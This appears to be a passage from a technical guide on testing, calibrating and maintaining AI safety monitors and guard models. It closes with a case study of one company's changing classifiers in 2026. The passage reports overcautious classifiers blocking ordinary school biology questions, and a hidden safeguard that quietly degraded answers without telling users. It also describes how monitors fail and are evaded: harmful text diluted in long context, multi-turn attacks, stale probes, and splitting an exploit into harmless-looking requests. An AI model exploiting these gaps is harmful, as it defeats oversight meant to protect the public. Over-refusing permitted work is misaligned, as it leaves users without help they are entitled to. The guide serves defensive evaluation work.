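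One reason is that six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. But probe accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on collections that mixed both kinds of prompt, and standard remedies such as reweighting the training data did not close the gap.

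Guard models can also perform much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

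Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The subtlety of many of the new prompts may also have contributed, as may the mix of harmful and harmless ones. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, whereas the public set seems to have included about 500 harmless conversations. A guard that rarely flags anything would do much better on the public set for that reason alone.

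### Ordinary traffic and hard harmless cases

Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of traffic. The 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured was based on about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. An operator needs about 100,000 conversations to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value. Reviewers would have to read only the 100 or so that the monitor flags, since an unflagged response cannot be a false positive.

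The test traffic should also differ from the data used to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They chose thresholds using prompts unrelated to programming, then measured false alarms on programming prompts.

Ordinary traffic contains few borderline cases, so the operator has to collect them separately. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Kramár and colleagues had security experts write harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. The researchers also generated conversations that seem to build towards an attack but never become malicious.

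Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of the experts' harmless questions and 11.5% of the harmless conversations. The last figure is rough because that set probably contained only 61 conversations, as every rate reported for it is a multiple of 1 in 61. A monitor's false positive rate on hard cases should not be quoted as its overall rate, but a sharp rise in that rate between versions suggests that the detector has started to react to the subject matter.

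### Other languages and long conversations

A test set in English can hide weaknesses in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that give a probability for each possible answer, a type often used in guardrails. The 17 tasks used matching questions in 14 languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, by about 2 points in widely used languages and 8 in Tamil.

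The models' confidence fell only half as much as their accuracy, so the same thresholds gave lower accuracy. A threshold chosen for 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. Training on a few thousand examples in the weaker language reduced large losses but did not remove them. A model's rank on an English leaderboard did not determine how much it lost.

Text length can matter even more. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful or harmless passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models and settings at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Detection fell by 50 points on average.

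| Guard model | Harmful caught, 256 words | Harmful caught, 4,096 words | Harmful caught, 32,768 words | Acceptable flagged, 256 words | Acceptable flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
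| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

WildGuard's false positive rate rose because about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as errors.

Detection falls as text gets longer mainly because the harmful share of the text shrinks. Adding neutral text cut detection from 76.0% to 25.1%, while repeating the harmful passage to reach the same lengths cut it only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Splitting long text into pieces and checking each one improved the average result of six guards by 22%. However, checking 16 pieces gives 16 chances of a false alarm, and a split can separate a question from its answer.

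Conversations with many turns are also harder to monitor because harm may emerge gradually. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both ranked synthetic conversations almost perfectly. On conversations written by people, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 fell to an AUROC of 0.695, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. Operators should therefore test with conversations as long as their real ones, preferably written by people.

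### Skilled people trying to defeat the monitor

The tests so far use fixed cases. In adaptive testing, skilled people see how the monitor responds and change their approach. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible. Fomin treats adaptive testing and testing on unseen collections as complementary, since a monitor can pass one and fail the other.

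A monitor that testers fail to break may still have weaknesses they did not find in the time they had. For example, paid testers found no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's two-model cascade, but outside experts did. The test report should therefore state who the testers were, how long they worked and what they could see. After a fix, the operator should bring in some new testers, because the original ones may keep returning to the approaches they know.

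### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the monitor scores live traffic and records the alerts it would have raised, but takes no action. Any existing monitor keeps operating as usual. Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitor this way for a month before reporting its 0.05% flag rate.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a smaller case, a monitor for an AI agent that was already in use. One rule flagged repeated stock phrases as a sign of fabricated content. On its first live run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers limited the rule to descriptive sentences, confirmed that it still caught all six of their known failures, and then ran the monitor for 26 days without an alert.

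Those 26 days are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. If days are independent, a monitor that raised false alarms on 11% of days would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 26 days. The run also provides no evidence about detection unless something harmful happened during it. And because nobody sees the alerts, a shadow run cannot show whether users will reword their requests, appeal or leave.

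If the operator already has a monitor, it can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and have reviewers read only the responses on which they disagree. For example, if both versions flag the same 400 responses out of a million, only the old one flags another 100 and only the new one flags another 150, reviewers can compare the two versions by reading 250 responses.

### What a clean result allows

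Suppose the monitor catches every harmful case in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A test with no misses in 300 harmful cases still allows a true miss rate of about 1%, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. With one miss in 300, the upper limit rises to 1.6%. Gao applies the same calculation to false alarms to find the smallest usable calibration set.

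As in calibration, rewordings of the same request add little evidence. If the 300 cases are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, they may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, and a monitor that catches them all could still have a miss rate of almost 10%. The cases must also be new. If the team finds five misses, fixes the monitor and reruns the same 300 cases, a perfect score shows only that the fixes worked on those five.

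Even a valid limit of 1% applies only to cases drawn at random from the same source as the test cases. Attackers choose their own cases, and once they find a wording that gets past the monitor, they can keep using it and share it with others.

### How model updates make probes stale

After release, traffic changes, the operator revises the norm, and the monitored model gets updates. A revised norm changes which responses count as errors, so reviewers must relabel the stored test cases before anyone compares results. Otherwise, a monitor that correctly follows the new rule will seem to have become less accurate.

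Model updates are a particular problem for probes, which read the model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested probes for four purposes on two models with 12 kinds of update, giving 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. A probe counted as badly degraded if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and as unusable if its AUROC was below 0.70.

Quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, badly degraded fewer than 2% of probes and made none unusable. Fine-tuning badly degraded 43% to 54% and made about 14% unusable. Probes for personal information degraded most often, with 57% badly degraded across all updates, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusals. In a small additional test, probes that read responses lost more than twice as much AUROC as probes that read prompts.

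Even a small update can cause this. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on only 256 or 512 examples of safe answers and refusals. The paper proposes describing activations by their similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, so that a probe depends less on one version of the model.

The information a probe uses usually remains in the model after an update. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment takes fewer resources than training new probes. It runs unlabelled text through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new activations into the old form. In one test, it repaired all 111 degraded probes, as measured by AUROC.

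### A good ranking with a broken threshold

AUROC can stay the same while the threshold starts flagging far more acceptable responses. Suppose the scores of acceptable responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the scores of all responses, their ranking does not change, so AUROC stays the same, but the monitor now flags 15% of acceptable responses.

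Shire and Kim (2026) found almost exactly this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both unchanged through 16 public model updates. The table shows five of these updates. Detection rates in the first two rows come from a different dataset than the rest.

| Update | False positive rate, compared with before | Detection rate | AUROC |
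|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | about 15 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base models | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, chat models | 2.3 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5, chat models | unchanged | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | about one-eighteenth | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

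The last row shows the most dangerous result for an operator. The probe's detection rate fell by half, while false alarms almost disappeared, which users would welcome. None of these probes was stale by the AUROC criteria in the earlier study.

In the first group of tests, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models already trained to follow instructions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what most operators do, but the groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts. With thresholds set for 5% false positives instead of 1%, the rate still doubled or halved in six of the 18 cases, down from 11.

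The overall false-positive rate can also hide a larger change in hard cases. When Phi-3 mini was updated to Phi-3.5 mini, false positives on the main test rose by only about a sixth, but the probe flagged twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts.

Realignment does not reliably fix the threshold. With one of the two versions that Shire and Kim tried, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. They got much better results by resetting the threshold. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores, which brought the average false positive rate within 2% of its target. This method needs no new labels, but it does not restore detection. For the Mistral update in the first row, the detection rate after the reset was 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The operator therefore also has to rerun its labelled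 harmful cases.

### What to track without labels

A monitor whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message, as Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out. The operator can still track several quantities that need no labels:

- the flag rate and, in a cascade, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on
- the distribution of scores, including those well below the threshold
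- the share of checks that return no valid verdict
- the time each check takes
- all of these by language, subject, length and software version

Invalid verdicts matter because software may read an empty answer as "safe". Leong gave three reasoning models a limit of 16 tokens for a safety score, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. They had used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning.

Leong detects changes in the scores by comparing the latest 100 or 200 with a fixed reference sample. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that fall below any given score. If 95% of reference scores are below 0.1 but only 75% of recent ones are, the gap at 0.1 is 20 percentage points. The method detected 87% of changes, after about 40 responses on average with the 100-score window. But the changes were drastic, with mostly harmful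 prompts replacing harmless ones. On mixed production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong first recalibrated the method on similar traffic.

Scores can also change without a loss of accuracy. In Shire and Kim's tests, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 97% of the updates that doubled or halved the false positive rate, but it also raised an alarm for 46% of those that did not. Their own check estimates the false positive rate at the threshold from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. It detected 92% and raised a false alarm for 10%. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold did about as well.

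*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a guard model's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It detected all ten kinds of attack that the researchers added to traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3. But attacks typically made up 11.5% of the traffic by the first alarm, so a small campaign could go unnoticed. With a limited number of new labels, its repairs restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases.

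### Look for misses in unflagged traffic

None of these quantities reveals a harmful response that the monitor scores as ordinary. Someone has to look for these misses, and random sampling is a poor way to find them. In the earlier example with two thresholds, the system released 58 harmful exchanges out of 10 million a day, so a random sample of 5,000 released exchanges would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one.

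The operator can concentrate on exchanges with fairly high scores. In that example, 38 of the 58 misses were among the 545,000 exchanges that the stronger detector had cleared. A sample of 100,000 of these would contain about seven misses. People cannot read that many exchanges, but a slower guard model can check them overnight. If it flags 1% of the sample, five reviewers can read the flagged exchanges in a day. Each confirmed miss represents about 5.5 in the full 545,000. The estimate will be too low if the slower guard overlooks the same cases as the detector.

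The other 20 misses were among 9.45 million exchanges with low scores, so even a sample of 100,000 would usually contain none of them. The operator can instead send known harmful test cases through the live system every day and count how many raise an alert. This exposes a broken detector quickly but misses any kind of harm that nobody thought to include. User reports and investigations of suspended accounts may uncover some of those harms.

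### When to recalibrate and how to roll back

The operator should recheck the threshold after any change to the monitored model, its standing instructions, the detector or the norm, and before opening the service to a new language or group of users. It should also recheck on a schedule, because traffic can change gradually.

When the flag rate rises, reviewers should read a sample of about 100 recent alerts before the operator raises the threshold. If a new jailbreak is causing the rise, a higher threshold will hide the attack. If most of the additional alerts are false, the operator can set a new threshold using recent responses that reviewers have confirmed as acceptable, then check how well the monitor detects the stored harmful cases.

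Rolling back is safe only if the model version, probe, threshold and norm still match. An old threshold applied to a new model's scores may flag 15 times too many responses or almost none. The operator should therefore store all four as one package and restore them together. A new package can start with 1% of traffic, with a rule agreed in advance, such as returning to the old package if the flag rate doubles or halves. If the old model is no longer available, a guard model that reads text can replace the probe while the team retrains it.

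### Symptoms and likely causes

Precision in this table comes from reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of alerts.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate rises, precision steady | More traffic on the monitored subject, honest and harmful alike | Traffic by subject and customer |
| Flag rate rises, precision rises | More attacks, perhaps a newly shared jailbreak | Similar wording across accounts |
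| Flag rate rises, precision falls | A new kind of harmless traffic, or an update that raised all scores | Stored harmless cases |
| Flag rate falls after a model update | A stale probe, or a model that now refuses more harmful requests itself | Stored harmful responses, scored with the new model |
| Flag rate drops suddenly to almost zero | A failed detector, or invalid verdicts that the software reads as safe | Share of checks without a valid verdict |
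| Flag rate steady, more test cases missed | False alarms have replaced correct alerts | Precision, and detection by type of harm |
| First stage passes on more traffic, final flag rate steady | First-stage scores have risen and the second stage is clearing the extra cases | First-stage scores on stored harmless cases |
| False alarms concentrated in one language or subject | Too few examples of it in the calibration set | False positive rate for that group |
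| Misses increase with length | Harmful passages diluted by other text | The same cases, split into shorter pieces |
| Measured accuracy falls after a rule change, flag rate steady | Test labels and detector follow different versions of the norm | Version of the norm behind each label |

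## A public case: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable models at least five times and published some figures for most of the changes. Users, outside testers and the US government reacted publicly, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of a company adjusting a live monitor.

### A launch with broad classifiers

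On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

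Anthropic made the classifiers too broad on purpose. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it no longer considered a narrow list of weapons-related topics sufficient. It worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative".

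The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but people who asked about biology triggered them constantly. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold for scientific research could not explain what a prion (a disease-causing protein) is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped partway through a task.

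### From silent to visible safeguards

Another safeguard operated without notifying users. It covered work on advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Fable 5's answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard would keep Fable 5 from helping the people most willing to break them. According to Fortune (2026), the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

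Outsiders could not check this figure or report false alarms. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position. It described the silent safeguard as the damaging part. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access.

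Anthropic reversed the silent handling of flagged requests on 10 June, one day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the developer interface would return a reason. The same subjects could still trigger an alert. Willison welcomed the visibility but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better.

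### An outside test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test from June 2026. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 of the same questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's classifiers and not from the script.

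| Subject | Why the test included it | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | No plausible danger | 0 of 45 |
| School biology | Ordinary coursework near a guarded subject | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Same | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Same | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | A subject the classifiers probably target | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Same | 0 of 15 |
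| All subjects | | 43 of 120 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes.

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and all the blocks fell in that half. With the same classifiers, a test with more philosophy questions would have had a lower rate. Eleven of the 43 blocks were on virology questions that Fable 5 was expected to flag, but the rate is still 36% (32 of 90) without virology and computer security.

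With 15 questions per subject, the rate for each subject is a rough estimate. A classifier that blocked 82% of school biology questions would block 15 out of 15 about 5% of the time. The write-up emphasises that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The questions were the first in each set, not a random sample, and the results may not hold later because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time. None of the questions was harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifiers miss harmful ones.

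The result is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 blocked 32 of the 45 questions on school biology, chemistry and medicine, or 71%. Suppose 4% of sessions involve these subjects, with five questions each, and nothing else triggers the classifiers. If blocks are independent and occur at the same rate, more than 99% of these sessions would contain at least one. About 4% of all sessions would then have a fallback, but a biology student would get one in almost every session.

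### Benchmark scores from two models

Fallbacks also made Fable 5's performance hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A testing program that saved only the answers could therefore attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. In the developer interface, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

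Testers scored fallback answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index of ten tests, saw fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks and included those answers in the score, and Fable 5 still came first. Vals AI published two sets of results, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals counted as failures |
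|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The difference can only come from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 38% of the questions. The overall index barely changed, just as the average over all sessions didn't show the effect on biology students.

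In Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents on long tasks, the safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The two groups contain different tasks, and the diverted ones may have been harder, so the gap does not measure how much switching models lowered the pass rate.

The right score depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot needs the combined score because it reflects the answers they will get. A developer who has not enabled fallback needs the score that counts refusals as failures. The score that leaves out flagged tasks comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but it covers only subjects that the classifiers do not flag.

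### The government order and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

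The government had reason to worry, because Anthropic had warned that models of this class could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and had justified the public release by the strength of its safeguards. Three days after the release, there was evidence of a way around those safeguards, and it was not yet clear how much more the method could unlock. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that the reported results did little harm, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have achieved with the same method.

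The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a newly trained classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

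Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch this technique, so the 99% figure does not show how well it catches others.

The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is to use. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could at least have argued about a specific rating.

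### A rewritten norm for biology

On 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

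In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement differently, stating that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology fallbacks. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on research that the company still wants to block. Cutting all fallbacks by 85% would leave 150, made up of the 100 on research and 50 on elementary questions, so fallbacks on elementary questions would fall by 94%. Cutting only the elementary fallbacks by 85% would leave 135 of them plus the 100 on research, so the total would fall by only 76.5%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions.

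### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are less likely to have the source code. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin than it would have liked, because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor.

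The company described the change as 60% fewer false positives and attributed part of it to the new rule on vulnerabilities. But when the system blocked vulnerability research that the old norm prohibited, that was a correct alert under that norm, not a false positive.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If all the blocks were in those two subjects, these figures imply that cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

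The September figure is for interventions per session in Claude Code and the November figure is for blocks across three products, so the two 60% cuts can't be multiplied to conclude that cybersecurity blocks had fallen to 16% of their earlier level. Blocks can also fall with identical classifiers if security professionals move to Mythos or stop asking Fable about their work.

### Fewer blocks or a better detector

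A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, by training a detector that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or by changing the norm to permit more. Users may not notice which method the company used, but the methods affect security very differently. In this invented example, scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and the two changes compared each cut false alarms by 85%.

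| Detector | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1% |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Better detector, new threshold | 1.5% | 1% |

Only the miss rate distinguishes the last two rows. Anthropic published much less about misses than about false alarms.

| Date | What changed | Published evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Broad classifiers with a large safety margin | Results from people trying to break the safeguards, but no overall miss rate |
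| 10 June | The action: a visible fallback replaced a silent one | No miss rate |
| 1 July | A retrained cybersecurity classifier that blocked more | Under 1% for the reported technique |
| 7 August | A rewritten norm and a retrained biology classifier | No miss rate |
| 1 September | A looser rule on finding vulnerabilities and an updated classifier | Almost no misses on a set of harmful examples |
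| 9 November | Fewer blocks in both subjects | A statement that the safeguards were as robust as before |

According to the published results, the new classifier introduced in July caught more of an attack but also flagged more harmless work. Lowering the old classifier's threshold would have had similar effects. The new classifier may also have been better at separating the reported technique from ordinary coding, but nobody outside the company can tell without the false positive rates from before and after the change.

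The August update combined a clearer norm with retraining, and Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. This is plausible, since a question about giraffes is easy to distinguish from one about growing a virus. But the company also moved the classifier's boundary closer to dangerous requests, and said only that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% fall in fallbacks therefore doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more of these requests.

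The best evidence of a better detector comes from Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that its classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful cybersecurity examples in one test but blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did. Those tasks, such as patching known flaws, were acceptable under both versions of the norm, so the looser rule on vulnerabilities does not explain the improvement. An automated attacker with 400 attempts per task also did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. However, small losses in detection cannot be seen in a test where the detector catches almost everything, and a language model decided which tasks counted as defensive.

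Outside tests give some idea of how well the safeguards resisted attackers who adapt, whether human or automated. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even with no successes on 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on similar questions could be about 3%.

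Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and did not get a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by dividing the work into requests that looked defensive or educational and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic considers the individual requests permitted and expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided. Changing the alert threshold would not reliably solve this problem, because a monitor that evaluates each request separately misses their shared purpose.
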